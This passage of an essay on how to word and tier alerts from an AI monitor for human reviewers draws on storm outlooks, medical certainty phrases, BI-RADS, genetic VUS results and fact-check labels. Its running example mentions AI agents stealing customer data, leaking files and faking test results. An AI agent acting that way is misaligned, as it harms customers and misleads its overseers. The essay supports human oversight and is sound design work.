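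The survey had no "don't know" option, so if people skipped the task, a random order counted as their answer. This lowers the share of correct answers, but random orders wouldn't make one particular mistake the most common answer. *The National Weather Service Storm Prediction Center's Convective Outlook* (Krocak, Ernst and colleagues, 2021) reviews nine studies of the outlook's words and colours. The same wrong order was the most common answer in three national surveys and a survey on Facebook.

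People who were good with numbers did better, but most still ranked the words incorrectly. Ernst and colleagues estimate that the chance of ranking them correctly was 6% for a person with the lowest score on a numeracy test and 16% for a person with the highest. A company therefore can't assume that technically skilled reviewers will work out an unclear order.

The order is confusing partly because of how the categories changed over time. Until 2014 the outlook's only categories were "slight", "moderate" and "high". "Slight" covered several levels of probability, and Bill Bunting of the Storm Prediction Center told Hutch Post (2021) that many people looked only at the words and missed the probabilities. Emergency managers wanted the categories to show these differences. The center added "marginal" at the bottom and split off the upper part of "slight" as "enhanced slight", then shortened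 this to "enhanced". The full phrase showed that the category was a kind of slight risk. Without "slight", readers have to guess what has been enhanced, and "enhanced" easily sounds worse than "moderate" because it suggests an increase.

The center tested the new categories in a survey on its website, but the results didn't conclusively show that users could interpret them. It also had little freedom to rename the higher categories, because emergency managers used "moderate" and "high" as triggers for their plans and the head of the federal disaster agency insisted that both stay unchanged. A company will also find it hard to rename its tiers once its reviewers' instructions and automatic safeguards depend on the names, so it should ask people to rank the names before it sends the first flag.

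### Colours and numbers

The outlook also gives each category a colour, running from green through yellow, orange and red to magenta. In the survey by Ernst and colleagues, 11.7% of people put all five colours in the official order, a higher share than for the words. But the most common order, chosen by 15.9%, put red above magenta. People know that green is safe and red is dangerous, but a colour beyond red has no familiar meaning. This mistake reverses the two most dangerous categories, whereas most people at least recognised "high" as the top word.

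The map helps readers more, because the colours surround the area of greatest risk like the rings of a target. But people often get the words without the map, for example on the radio. Krocak and colleagues' review found mixed evidence on whether showing words and colours together improves how people rank the tiers.

Krocak, Ripberger and colleagues, in *Exploring the Differences in SPC Convective Outlook Interpretation*, tested numbers instead. In 2020 they asked 3,000 American adults to imagine receiving a tornado forecast for that evening at eight on a Saturday morning. Each person saw one of 15 phrases, such as "a slight risk", "a level 2 of 5 risk" or "a 5% chance", and rated their concern from 0 to 100. The table shows the median ratings for the three middle categories:

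| Wording | Slight, level 2, 5% | Enhanced, level 3, 15% | Moderate, level 4, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 50 | 65 | 50 |
| Level only | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Percentage only | 20 | 37.5 | 50 |
| Word and level | 50 | 75 | 55 |
| Word and percentage | 20 | 50 | 45 |

When people saw only a numbered level or only a percentage, they worried more as the risk rose. When they also saw the word, "enhanced" again worried them more than "moderate", even with "level 3 of 5" printed beside "enhanced" and "level 4 of 5" beside "moderate". Percentages narrowed the gap but didn't reverse it. People's ratings of how likely they were to change their plans followed much the same pattern, except that "enhanced" and "moderate" tied when shown with percentages.

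This limits the previous section's advice to print a number next to a word. The number helps readers interpret a word that is already roughly right, but it may not correct a misleading one. The experiment also resembles a reviewer's situation better than a ranking task does, because each person saw only one phrase, and a flag usually arrives without the other tiers beside it. However, it measured what people said they would feel and do, and only about 200 people saw each phrase.

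The review by Krocak and colleagues tentatively favors levels over percentages, in part because levels caused more concern. That is a weak reason, since more concern is better only if people were too calm before. A level shows how a risk ranks but not how large it is. In the experiment, "Level 4 of 5" stood for a 30% forecast, but it could easily sound like an 80% chance. An AI flag marked "level 3 of 3" would sound just as alarming after the tenfold drop in real problems, even though the tier's precision fell from 60% to 13%.

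Levels can also run in either direction. Level 5 is the worst in the storm outlook, but level 1 was the most severe in the hospital drug alerts described earlier. Many software teams also number their worst incidents 1, so a reviewer from one of those teams might leave a "level 3" flag until last even if 3 is the highest level. Writing "level 3 of 3 (highest)" makes the order clear.

### One colour for likelihood and impact

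The Met Office, the UK's weather service, avoids most confusion about the order of its warning levels by using only yellow, amber and red. Each warning's colour depends on its position on a grid with four levels of likelihood and four levels of impact. The Met Office reserves red for weather that is very likely to have severe effects.

The order of the three colours is easy to learn, but the colour alone doesn't show how likely or how severe the disruption is. Yellow can mean that minor disruption is likely or that severe disruption is possible but unlikely, and these call for different preparations. If minor disruption is likely, a commuter might leave home half an hour early. If severe disruption is possible, a family beside a river might move its valuables upstairs, even though the house will probably stay dry. The headline "yellow warning for rain" omits this difference, so readers have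 to open the full warning, where the Met Office marks the relevant square of the grid.

The Storm Prediction Center recently moved towards separating the two. Its maps used to mark areas at risk of especially severe weather with one kind of hatching, whether the risk was of a strong tornado or a catastrophic one. On 3 March 2026 the center introduced conditional intensity groups, numbered 1 to 3, which indicate how severe the storms could be if they form. The National Weather Service (2026) contrasts a day with widespread but mostly ordinary wind damage (high coverage, low intensity) with a day with only one or two storms that could be extreme (low coverage, high intensity).

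The five words remain, but accounts differ on what they now measure. FOX Weather's *NOAA's Storm Prediction Center debuts revamp to severe weather outlooks this season* (2026) reports that the categories still represent the probability and coverage of severe weather. Newser's *Weather Service Has Updated How It's IDing Storms* (2026), which cites the Washington Post, reports that forecasters can now raise the category when isolated storms could be especially intense. If Newser is right, an "enhanced" risk is ambiguous in the same way as a yellow warning, though the intensity group beside it can resolve the ambiguity.

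FOX Weather also uses numbered levels for both scales in its graphics. A viewer who hears "level 3" could take it for the middle of the risk scale or the top of the intensity scale. The same confusion could happen on a flag that shows "likelihood 3" next to "severity 3", so it would be safer to number one field and describe the other in words, such as "customer data exposed".

### Tags that state the evidence

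A tornado warning can be based on a radar signal or a sighting, and the National Weather Service adds a tag to show which. "Radar indicated" means that radar shows signs of a tornado but nobody has confirmed it, and "observed" means that the tornado is confirmed. A severe thunderstorm warning can carry a third tag, "tornado possible". These tags give the status of the evidence, which few people in the Mid-South survey knew.

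Other alerts give the source in more detail. The National Weather Service's *NWS Hazard Simplification (Haz Simp) Project Update* (2023) includes a sample flash flood warning that lists county officials and radar estimates as its sources. The warning also includes a report from the local emergency call center of flooding on a named street. In 2026 the service was collecting comments on a proposal to add tags to its fire warnings showing the main reasons for each one.

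A tag could make people more or less likely to take shelter. "Observed" removes one reason to delay. "Radar indicated" might persuade some people to wait until somebody sees the tornado, which would lose them the extra time that radar gives. At night, the tornado may arrive before anyone sees it. A weather service therefore needs to know whether people take shelter when they see each tag, as well as whether they understand it.

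The word "possible" can also confuse people, because the weather service uses it in two tiers. It appears in the definition of a watch, which means that conditions could produce a dangerous event, and in a tag on a warning for a storm that already exists. A listener who connects the word with watches may think there is still plenty of time.

A reviewer could mistakenly treat a flag marked "monitor only" like a "radar indicated" weather warning and leave it until someone else confirms it. But the reviewer is usually the one who is supposed to confirm it. The wording "No one has read this session yet" makes that role clearer, and it shows that the flag is unconfirmed without suggesting that the problem is unlikely.

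### A 30% chance of rain

Replacing words with numbers works only if readers know what the number refers to. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% chance of rain tomorrow*, asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. Meteorologists mean that it will rain on three out of ten days with conditions like tomorrow's. New York was the only city where most people chose this answer, and about a third there did not. People in every European city rated it the least appropriate of the answers offered. They preferred the answer that it will rain for 30% of the time, followed by rain in 30% of the area.

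These people understood the number 30 but disagreed about its reference class, the set of things that the percentage is a share of. Someone who expects rain for 30% of the day will think the forecast was wrong if the day stays dry, although seven in ten days with that forecast should be dry. Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend that forecasters state the reference class.

The storm outlook's percentages have a less familiar reference class. They give the chance of severe weather within 25 miles of a point, an area of nearly 2,000 square miles. The chance that a tornado will hit a particular house is far smaller. In the experiment by Krocak and colleagues, the forecast was for tornadoes "at your location", so some participants may have thought the 5% applied to their own home. The review by Krocak and colleagues also describes people who thought the outlook showed the danger at that moment,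 when it summarises a whole day.

A percentage in a monitor's alert can be unclear in a similar way, because it could refer to one action or a whole session. Suppose a monitor flags single actions, and 5% of its flags are real problems. If the flags are independent, a session with 20 flagged actions has about a 64% chance of containing at least one real problem. Flags usually aren't independent, because one harmless habit can trigger the monitor repeatedly, so the true figure could be much lower. A reviewer who sees "5%" at the top of that session can't tell which meaning is intended. The wording "About 1 in 20 flagged actions like this one is a real problem" makes clear that the figure applies to each action.

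### From storm warnings to AI flags

The finding about order should carry over to AI flags, because it depends on how people understand ordinary English words. "Suspected" and "possible" are at least as hard to rank as "enhanced" and "moderate". In the mpox definitions described earlier, "suspect" is the lowest tier, but a reader could reasonably think that suspecting something requires more evidence than calling it possible. Adding a tier called "elevated" between "possible" and "likely" would repeat the Storm Prediction Center's mistake with "enhanced".

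People who read weather warnings have two advantages over most reviewers. Broadcasters explain the terms to the public every storm season, while only the vendor and a few customers may know what a monitor's labels mean. The public also gets frequent feedback on everyday forecasts, because people can see whether it rained, while reviewers get feedback only on the flags they open. If the public still confuses the weather terms after decades of use, reviewers are unlikely to understand a new set of private labels without an explanation.

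On the other hand, a company knows who its reviewers are. It can train them, ask them to rank the labels before they start and change a label that fails, at least until other systems depend on it. A weather service can't do this with a whole country. Reviewers will also see the same few labels hundreds of times, whereas many people in the surveys may rarely have looked at a storm outlook. The survey error rates are therefore a better guide to how reviewers will read the labels in their first week than in their second year.

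For the top tier in the running example, a label that uses these lessons might read "Level 3 of 3 (highest): about 6 in 10 flags like this one are real". The level gives the order, and the frequency gives the size of the risk and its reference class. Krocak and colleagues tested levels and percentages separately but never together, so a company using this format should check that the two don't interfere with each other. The middle tier most needs this check, because "level 2 of 3" may make a flag sound much more likely to be real than "1 in 20".

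## Agree on meanings and next steps: lessons from medical reports

Most people who hear a storm forecast have never been trained in its terms. Doctors read the same phrases in medical reports for years, so they are a better comparison for an experienced reviewer of AI flags. Pathologists examine tissue under a microscope, radiologists examine scans, and both write reports for the doctor treating the patient. If a report calls a lump "suspicious for" cancer, the surgeon has to work out how sure the writer was.

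### What doctors write and what their colleagues read

Lindley, Gillies and Hassell (2014), in *Communicating diagnostic uncertainty in surgical pathology reports*, examined 1,500 reports and found that 35% had a phrase expressing uncertainty in the diagnosis. They then asked 76 physicians at tumor boards, the meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment, to rate the certainty of diagnoses with such phrases as a percentage. The answers varied widely. Pathologists also disagreed with each other, so a surgeon can't solve the problem by learning what pathologists mean by a phrase.

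Libre Pathology, a wiki, lists some of that survey's scores, which run from 0 (uncertain) to 100 (certain). "Cannot rule out" scored 55 and "indefinite for" scored 52. Taken literally, "cannot rule out cancer" fits any chance above zero. If a pathologist uses it for a 5% chance of cancer and the surgeon reads it as 55%, the surgeon overestimates the chance by a factor of 11. The phrase is just as unhelpful on an AI flag, because a monitor also can't rule out data theft in most of the sessions it doesn't flag.

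Gibson, McKinnon and Bentley surveyed pathologists, clinicians and doctors in training at several centers for *Communicating certainty in pathology reports* (2022). Respondents agreed most on the meaning of "diagnostic of" and "consistent with", and least on "suspicious for" and "compatible with". The difference between "consistent with" and "compatible with" is surprising because they are near synonyms in everyday English. Neither claims much, since an open window is consistent with both a burglary and a warm day. Doctors have apparently learned a more definite meaning for "consistent with" but not for "compatible with".

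People outside the profession haven't learned that meaning. AuntMinnie's *For the patient's sake, radiology reports must be clear* describes research in which patients didn't always interpret certainty terms the way radiologists and referring physicians did. A team of security analysts and engineers reviewing AI flags could have the same problem. An analyst might write "consistent with data theft" to mean that theft is nearly certain, and an engineer might think it means only that nothing contradicts theft.

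*Likelihood of Neoplasia for Diagnoses Modified by Probability Terms*, a study of lymph node samples from dogs and cats, notes that confusion over probability terms has affected treatment decisions, including decisions to put an animal down.

### Five phrases with percentages

One remedy is to give writers a short list of phrases and define each one. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York introduced a list for its radiologists in 2009, which Panicek and Hricak, in *How sure are you, doctor?*, describe:

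| Phrase | Chance that the finding is real |
|---|---|
| Consistent with | Above 90% |
| Suspicious for, or probable | About 75% |
| Possible | About 50% |
| Less likely | About 25% |
| Unlikely | Below 10% |

The radiologist estimates the chance, picks the matching phrase and writes it in the report. Every report includes the list, so the reader can look up the phrase there.

Wibmer, Vargas and colleagues (2014) studied the effect of the list. Before the hospital introduced it, the radiologists had used 49 different expressions for their level of certainty. A surgeon reading the reports could hardly have told 49 levels apart, and the researchers had to merge them into 20 groups before analysing them. The researchers allowed two years for radiologists to get used to the list, so a company shouldn't expect its reviewers to change their wording in a week.

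Fewer phrases make reports more uniform, but that doesn't prove that surgeons read the phrases correctly. Even a list printed in every report probably helps less than a percentage in brackets beside the phrase, as in the experiments described earlier.

Some of the phrases could also be clearer. "Suspicious for" is one of the two phrases whose meaning doctors agreed on least in the survey by Gibson and colleagues. "Less likely" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify a comparison. If a report names two diagnoses, a reader could think the second is just less likely than the first, which might still give it a 45% chance. The list also has no obvious phrase for a chance of 85%.

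Other hospitals divide the scale differently. In *Radiologist Preferences, Agreement, and Variability in Phrases Used to Convey Diagnostic Certainty* (2019), an expert panel divided certainty into six levels, which the paper describes as arbitrary. A doctor who changes hospitals may therefore have to learn a new list.

### Check the phrases against what happened

A radiologist can follow a list that defines "probable" and still be wrong too often. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, measured how often radiologists' phrases turned out to be right. They collected 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, and treated the CT report as the correct answer because a CT scan shows more detail than an X-ray.

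A language model extracted each finding and its certainty phrase from the reports. The researchers used a survey of radiologists to represent the meaning of each phrase as a spread of probabilities, because people use a phrase for a range of chances and don't all use the same range. They could then compare the chance that a phrase implied with the share of findings that the CT report supported.

Findings that radiologists described with weak words such as "possible" were generally real more often than the words implied, and those described with strong words such as "likely" were real less often. Radiologists also tended to be underconfident about atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and overconfident about infection. Individual radiologists had their own habits, such as preferring "may" or "likely".

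Wang and colleagues then calculated which words to use instead in each group of reports. As a simplified example with single percentages, suppose "likely" implies 75%, but only 60% of the findings with that label are real. The error is 15 percentage points. If "possible" implies 50%, using it for the same findings would reduce the error to 10 points. The researchers calculated the change in error for every possible swap and selected the best ones, while trying to keep the overall mix of words similar. For edema, which is fluid in the lungs, the selected swaps replaced "present" and "likely" with "may". The swaps reduced the error on reports set aside for testing but didn't eliminate it, partly because a short list of words can't match every percentage.

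Better calibration can make a report less useful. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have edema and a radiologist writes "may have edema" for all of them. If "may" means 50%, the radiologist is perfectly calibrated, but the reports don't help anyone decide whom to treat. MIT's *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists' diagnostic reports* describes a doctor who reads "possible" pneumonia and orders a CT scan to confirm it. A doctor who reads "likely" might reasonably start treatment before the scan. If the report says "may" in both cases, the doctor can't tell them apart.

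The same could happen to a monitor's labels. After the tenfold drop in real problems, tier A is right only 13% of the time, so "small chance" describes it better than "likely". But if tier B already has that label, the reviewer can no longer tell which flags to open first. The company would need to give each tier its own number or keep the level in the label.

The study is an imperfect measure of radiologists' accuracy. Doctors often order a CT scan because an X-ray was unclear, so these patients probably had more doubtful findings than most. Edema can also clear before the second scan, which would make a correct X-ray report look wrong. The researchers also made the swaps by computer and didn't test whether radiologists would accept the advice or could follow it. Changing labels is easier for a monitor's designer, because software can start using a new one the same day.

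### A category that comes with a next step

Even a well-calibrated phrase leaves the reader to decide what to do. Breast radiologists have a system that also recommends the next step, called the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). The American College of Radiology (ACR) first published it in 1993. *BI-RADS Classification*, a study guide, gives the main risk bands:

| Category | Meaning | Chance of cancer | Usual next step |
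|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | Not yet assessed | More images, or earlier images for comparison |
| 1 and 2 | Negative or benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | At most 2% | Another scan after a short interval |
| 4A | Low suspicion | 2–10% | Biopsy |
| 4B | Moderate suspicion | 10–50% | Biopsy |
| 4C | High suspicion | 50–95% | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | At least 95% | Biopsy |
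| 6 | Cancer already proved by biopsy | Known | Treatment |

The radiologist first describes the finding in standard terms, such as the shape of a mass and how sharp its edges are. These features guide the choice of category, and each category has a recommendation attached. Later, the clinic checks which patients turned out to have cancer and compares that with the categories they were given.

The name "probably benign" would mislead by itself. People usually read "probably" as 70% or 75%, so a patient could conclude she has a one in four chance of cancer, when the chance is at most one in 50. Category 3 already means a low risk and another scan soon, so the doctor doesn't have to interpret the word. The extra scan shows whether the finding is changing, and most patients avoid a biopsy.

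The 2% boundary works like the cut-off for opening a flag. By the earlier rule, a biopsy is worthwhile above 2% if the harm from a delayed cancer diagnosis is about 50 times the harm from an unnecessary biopsy. The system applies that judgement to every report, so individual doctors don't have to make their own based on the report's wording.

Categories 0 and 6 describe the status of the evidence. A radiologist who needs another image chooses category 0 instead of guessing at a probability. ACR (2025) announced the current edition, BI-RADS v2025, in December. This edition divides category 0 according to whether the radiologist needs new images or earlier ones (Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues, 2026, *BI-RADS v2025*). The rest of the category structure is unchanged. Radiologists should not use category 0 for a finding that already looks suspicious, because that would delay the biopsy.

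Observed cancer rates match the categories fairly well. The new edition extends 4A, 4B and 4C to MRI, and Minichetti and colleagues cite studies of biopsies recommended after MRI scans. Cancer rates ranged from 2.5% to 14.2% in category 4A, from 21.4% to 41.2% in 4B and from 77.2% to 83.3% in 4C. The ranges didn't overlap, and only the highest rate for 4A was outside its official band. These figures show that the categories are accurate, at least for suspicious MRI findings, but they don't measure whether patients or doctors understand them.

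All three subcategories lead to a biopsy, which seems to break the earlier rule that an extra tier should lead to a different action, but the difference between them can matter afterward. A benign result is expected for a 4A finding, while for a 4C finding it gives the doctor good reason to ask whether the needle missed the tumor. A monitor's designer could likewise keep a finer grade to help reviewers decide when to doubt their own conclusion that nothing is wrong.

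The categories stay accurate partly because the committee changes them as evidence accumulates. For example, radiologists used to put a single widened milk duct in category 4A. Studies then found that cancer was unlikely if the patient had no symptoms and the scan showed nothing else suspicious, so the new edition allows radiologists to call such a duct benign. According to the ACR's list of changes, the new edition also adds the outcomes of category 3 findings to the basic audit, so a clinic can check whether fewer than 2% of its "probably benign" findings turn out to be cancer. This check is useful because radiologists still misuse category 3 after three decades.

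### When doctors and patients read "uncertain" as "positive"

The middle tier is especially easy to misread, because it can mean a moderate risk or a lack of evidence. In genetic testing, for example, laboratories call a change in a gene such as *BRCA1* or *BRCA2* pathogenic if it greatly increases the risk of breast cancer, and benign if it is harmless. If the evidence doesn't settle which it is, they report a variant of uncertain significance (VUS).

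US guidelines advise doctors not to base treatment on a VUS. Kurian, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Gaps in Incorporating Germline Genetic Testing Into Treatment Decision-Making*, examined whether patients and surgeons follow this advice. They surveyed women in Georgia and Los Angeles County soon after surgery for early breast cancer, and 666 of them had taken a genetic test. The table shows the estimated chance that a typical patient had both breasts removed, depending on her test result and her risk of carrying a harmful mutation before the test:

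| Test result | Higher risk before the test | Average risk before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic mutation | 80% | 85% |
| VUS | 43% | 51% |
| No mutation | 34% | 42% |

About half of average-risk women with a VUS had this operation, but so did 42% of similar women with no mutation. The VUS therefore accounts for at most about nine percentage points, and that difference is uncertain because only about 60 women had a VUS. Most of the women probably chose the operation for other reasons, such as fear of a second cancer.

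The surgeons' answers are better evidence of misreading. Among surgeons who treated few breast cancer patients, 50% said they managed patients with a *BRCA1* or *BRCA2* VUS the same way as patients with a pathogenic mutation, compared with 24% of those who treated the most. Experience may explain the difference, but so could training or access to genetic counselors.

Nunez, Govind and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Variant of Uncertain Significance (VUS) Genetic Testing Results*, studied 326 patients in South Florida who could have had a smaller operation. Surgeons removed both breasts in 23 of the 91 patients with a VUS (25%) and 35 of the 235 with a negative result (15%). After adjustment for age, stage and other factors, the odds of having both breasts removed rather than a lumpectomy were about two times higher with a VUS than with a negative result, though the true ratio could be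 anywhere from 1.1 to 4.4.

The paper's abstract gives the two rates as 39.7% and 24.8%, but these are the shares of double mastectomy and lumpectomy patients, respectively, who had a VUS. This is the same mistake as reading a detector's hit rate as its precision, and it makes double mastectomy look much more common among patients with a VUS than it was.

Other evidence suggests that many patients and doctors do understand the result. Nunez and colleagues acknowledge that two later studies led by Allison Kurian found no difference between patients with a VUS and those with a negative result. In *Rates of Variants of Uncertain Significance Among Patients With Breast Cancer*, none of the 103 patients without metastatic disease had both breasts removed as a precaution. *Use of breast surveillance* followed 889 women with an increased genetic risk, and those with a VUS had preventive mastectomies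 at about one-sixth the rate of those with a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant. Some surgeons do misread the result, but how often this changes an operation probably depends on the clinic.

Most uncertain results that laboratories later resolve turn out to be harmless. *Improvement of variant reclassification in genetic neurodevelopmental conditions* reports that 73% to 91% of reclassifications in cancer tests are downgrades to benign, after a median of 1.17 years. In *Reclassification of variants of uncertain significance by race, ethnicity, and ancestry*, the wait averaged 2.6 to 3.3 years, depending on the group. A woman who needs surgery soon can't wait that long, and she can't reverse a mastectomy if the laboratory later reclassifies her result as benign.

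If about nine in ten resolved variants are harmless, someone who reads "uncertain" as 50% overestimates the risk about fivefold. But the average also hides large differences. Bennett, Karbassi and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct rates of VUS reclassification are observed when subclassifying VUS*, point out that the category covers every probability from 10% to 90%. They examined 151,368 variants from four laboratories that had divided it into low, middle and high groups:

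| Group | Downgrades for each upgrade |
|---|---|
| VUS-low | 9 |
| VUS-mid | 6 |
| VUS-high | 1.4 |

None of the VUS-low variants were reclassified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. One laboratory already leaves this group out of most reports on hereditary cancer tests, which spares patients a worrying result that is very unlikely to matter. For VUS-high variants, Bennett and colleagues recommend investigating further, for example by testing relatives to see whether the variant occurs in those with the disease. However, the laboratories used different criteria, and about 97% of all variants kept their classification during the study. Full records from two laboratories showed that they had assessed most variants only once, so an old VUS may be uncertain only because nobody has reassessed it.

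VUS-mid still combines variants with conflicting evidence and variants with no evidence, and a company that labels an AI session "unresolved" could mix up the same two situations. A manager could also read "unresolved" on an agent's record as a mild form of guilty, so the label should give the reason and state what to do in the meantime. The right default need not match medicine's. Surgeons should not act on a VUS alone, partly because a mastectomy is permanent, but a company can pause an agent and restart it the next day, so a pause may be sensible for a serious suspicion even when the evidence is weak. A clear label might read "Reviewed, no conclusion: part of the transcript is missing. Keep the agent's access to customer data off until Friday's second review."

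### Does one vocabulary fit every case?

Doctors have good reasons to resist fixed lists. *What factors influence cellular pathologists' confidence in case reporting?* explains that the features pathologists see lie on a continuous scale, so any boundary separates some almost identical cases. Pathologists also hedge for many reasons, including a small tissue sample, missing patient information, a rare disease, inexperience and fear of lawsuits. "Possible" covers all of these, although they call for different responses. A small sample may require another biopsy, while missing information may require only a phone call.

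A fixed next step can also be too rigid. AuntMinnie's *New BI-RADS uncouples assessment and management* (2014) reports that the fifth edition of BI-RADS separated the category from the recommendation. The categories still come with default recommendations, but a radiologist can recommend something else when the patient's circumstances justify it. This was particularly useful in category 3, where a radiologist might want to comment on whether a biopsy is needed.

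Work by Wang and colleagues suggests a more serious objection. Radiologists' words were more accurate for some diseases than for others, so "likely edema" and "likely atelectasis" could imply the same chance but be right at different rates. A standard vocabulary would make this harder to notice because the reports would look consistent. For a monitor, the separate precision checks suggested earlier would reveal the difference.

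On the other hand, experts who choose their own words convey less detail than they intend. A pathologist may mean different things by "suspicious for" and "compatible with", but that difference is lost if the surgeon reads the phrases another way. Free wording also makes errors hard to count. Wang and colleagues needed a language model to extract the phrases before they could check them, while a clinic that uses BI-RADS can compare category numbers with outcomes directly.

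It therefore makes sense to fix the wording of the grade and leave the explanation as free text. The grade gives the chance that the flag is real and the default next step, and the explanation gives the reason for the doubt in one sentence. A tier B flag could read, "About 1 in 20 flags like this one is real. Open the session. The monitor could not see which file the agent attached." A reviewer who already has the file can check it without reading the whole session.

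Reviewers should also be able to override the default, as radiologists can, as long as they record why. If they override it for 2% of a tier's flags, those are probably unusual cases, but a rate of 40% probably means the tier combines problems that need different responses. In that case, the recorded reasons will help the designer decide how to divide the tier.

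## Plan for how unflagged and uncertain items will be read: lessons from content labels

In the running example, the monitor flags 5,600 of 100,000 sessions and leaves the other 94,400 without a label. People draw conclusions from a missing label too. A manager who finds no flag on an agent's session might think the agent did nothing wrong, the monitor hasn't read the session yet, or the monitor couldn't read it.

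Social media companies have had this problem for years, because fact-checkers can label only a small part of what people post. Researchers have used these labels to study how people read unlabeled posts and posts that fact-checkers couldn't determine were true or false.

### What a warning does to the items without one

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, tested how warnings on some false headlines affect belief in the rest. In the summer of 2017 they showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines in Facebook's format, half of them true and half false. A control group saw no warnings. For everyone else, six of the 12 false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook was using at the time. Participants rated the accuracy of each headline, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1:

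| Headline | Control group | Group that saw warnings |
|---|---|---|
| False, with a warning | – | 0.187 |
| False, no warning | 0.220 | 0.229 |
| True, no warning | 0.530 | 0.542 |

The warnings reduced belief in the headlines that carried them but raised belief in the headlines without them, both true and false. This second result is called the implied truth effect. Both effects were small, perhaps because many people didn't notice the warnings, and the implied truth effect was about a third as large as the warning effect. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, 21.5% answered that someone had checked and verified the headline.

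The second experiment used a more obvious label, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants all used social media and were willing to share political content there. They saw 32 headlines, half of them true, and learned beforehand that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of them. One group saw no stamps, and another saw "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false headlines. A third group also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true ones. The table shows how often people would consider sharing each kind of headline:

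| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

With "FALSE" stamps alone, people became more willing to share false headlines that had no stamp. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this effect and cut the share of people who believed that unstamped headlines had passed a check from 38.3% to 16.0%. But people then doubted true headlines without a stamp and shared fewer of them than if there had been no stamps at all.

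The participants who trusted unstamped headlines more were reasoning sensibly. In the group with only "FALSE" stamps, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines (80%) were true, compared with 50% of all headlines. In the group with both kinds of stamp, four of the eight unstamped headlines were true, so a missing stamp gave no information about accuracy.

Pennycook and colleagues show with Bayes' theorem that a rational reader should trust unlabeled items somewhat more whenever only false ones get labels. In a simplified version without checking errors, let *t* be the share of all items that are true and *c* the share that somebody has checked. Then

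chance that an unlabeled item is true = *t* / (*t* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *c*))

If half of the items are true and fact-checkers check 75% of them, an unlabeled item has an 80% chance of being true. If they check only 1%, the chance is 50.3%, and a missing label should hardly affect anyone's opinion. So the harm comes mostly from readers who overestimate how many items are checked.

The researchers warn that labels could increase belief in false news overall if fact-checkers label fewer than a third of false headlines. In the second experiment, a stamp reduced sharing by 13.7 percentage points and a missing stamp increased it by 6.4, so the effects would cancel out if about 32% of false headlines had stamps. This assumes that the implied truth effect stays the same size when labels are rare. The researchers acknowledge that it may shrink if people believe most headlines go unchecked, which the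 formula also predicts.

### Is the effect large enough to matter?

Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020) looked for the same effect in *Real Solutions for Fake News?* and didn't detect it. In May 2017 they showed 2,561 Americans six false headlines and three true ones. Some groups saw a warning tag on four of the false headlines. Belief in the two untagged false headlines rose by 0.02 points on a four-point scale with one kind of tag and by 0.04 with another, and chance could explain either difference.

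This result is consistent with the earlier one. The first experiment by Pennycook and colleagues found an effect of about 0.03 points on the same scale, and Clayton and colleagues note that their own experiment wasn't precise enough to detect an effect that small. The true effect of the first tag could be anywhere from a fall of 0.07 points to a rise of 0.11.

The implied truth effect is therefore probably real but slight when people barely notice the labels. It was larger when people knew that somebody had checked most of the items, and reviewers of AI flags usually know that their monitor has checked most sessions. If the monitor has read every session, reviewers are right to trust a missing flag, since in the running example only one unflagged session in 19,000 contains a problem.

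They can still trust it too much, for two reasons that Pennycook and colleagues raise about news. Fact-checkers mostly label stories that are plainly false, which could make merely misleading ones seem more accurate. Similarly, a monitor that checks only for stolen data will leave a session unflagged if the agent faked its test results, and a reader could conclude that the agent did nothing wrong. Checking also takes time. In 2017 Facebook took more than three days to tag a story after fact-checkers had disputed it, and until then the story looked like any other. A session that ended ten minutes ago may have no flag because the monitor hasn't checked it yet.

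### "Disputed" or "rated false"

The experiment by Clayton and colleagues also compared two wordings of the tag. Some people saw false headlines tagged "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact", and others saw "Rated false by Snopes.com and PolitiFact". Without a tag, 29% of people thought the headlines were somewhat or very accurate. "Disputed" reduced this to 19%, and "Rated false" to 16%.

Having any tag mattered more than its wording, but "Rated false" worked better than "Disputed". "Disputed" leaves open who is right. A reader could take it to mean that the fact-checkers disagreed with each other, or that Facebook didn't fully stand behind them, while "Rated false" gives the result of the check. A flag marked "Under discussion" is similarly unclear if a reviewer has already found that the agent leaked a file.

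The researchers also tested a general warning, shown before the headlines, that some articles are misleading. It reduced belief in false headlines by 0.08 points and in true ones by 0.12. A notice above a queue saying that the monitor makes mistakes might likewise make reviewers a little more doubtful of every flag without helping them tell correct flags from mistaken ones.

Facebook introduced its "Disputed" flags in December 2016 and dropped them a year later. According to *Replacing Disputed Flags With Related Articles* (Lyons, 2017), it did so because a strong image such as a red flag might entrench the beliefs it was meant to correct, and because people shared false stories less when Facebook showed related articles beside them instead. Product designer Jeff Smith added that it took too many clicks to find out what was false about a story (IBTimes UK, *Facebook explains why it will no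 longer use red 'Disputed Flags'*). Facebook's *navigating ethical design in tech* adds that flags often drew more attention to the disputed material.

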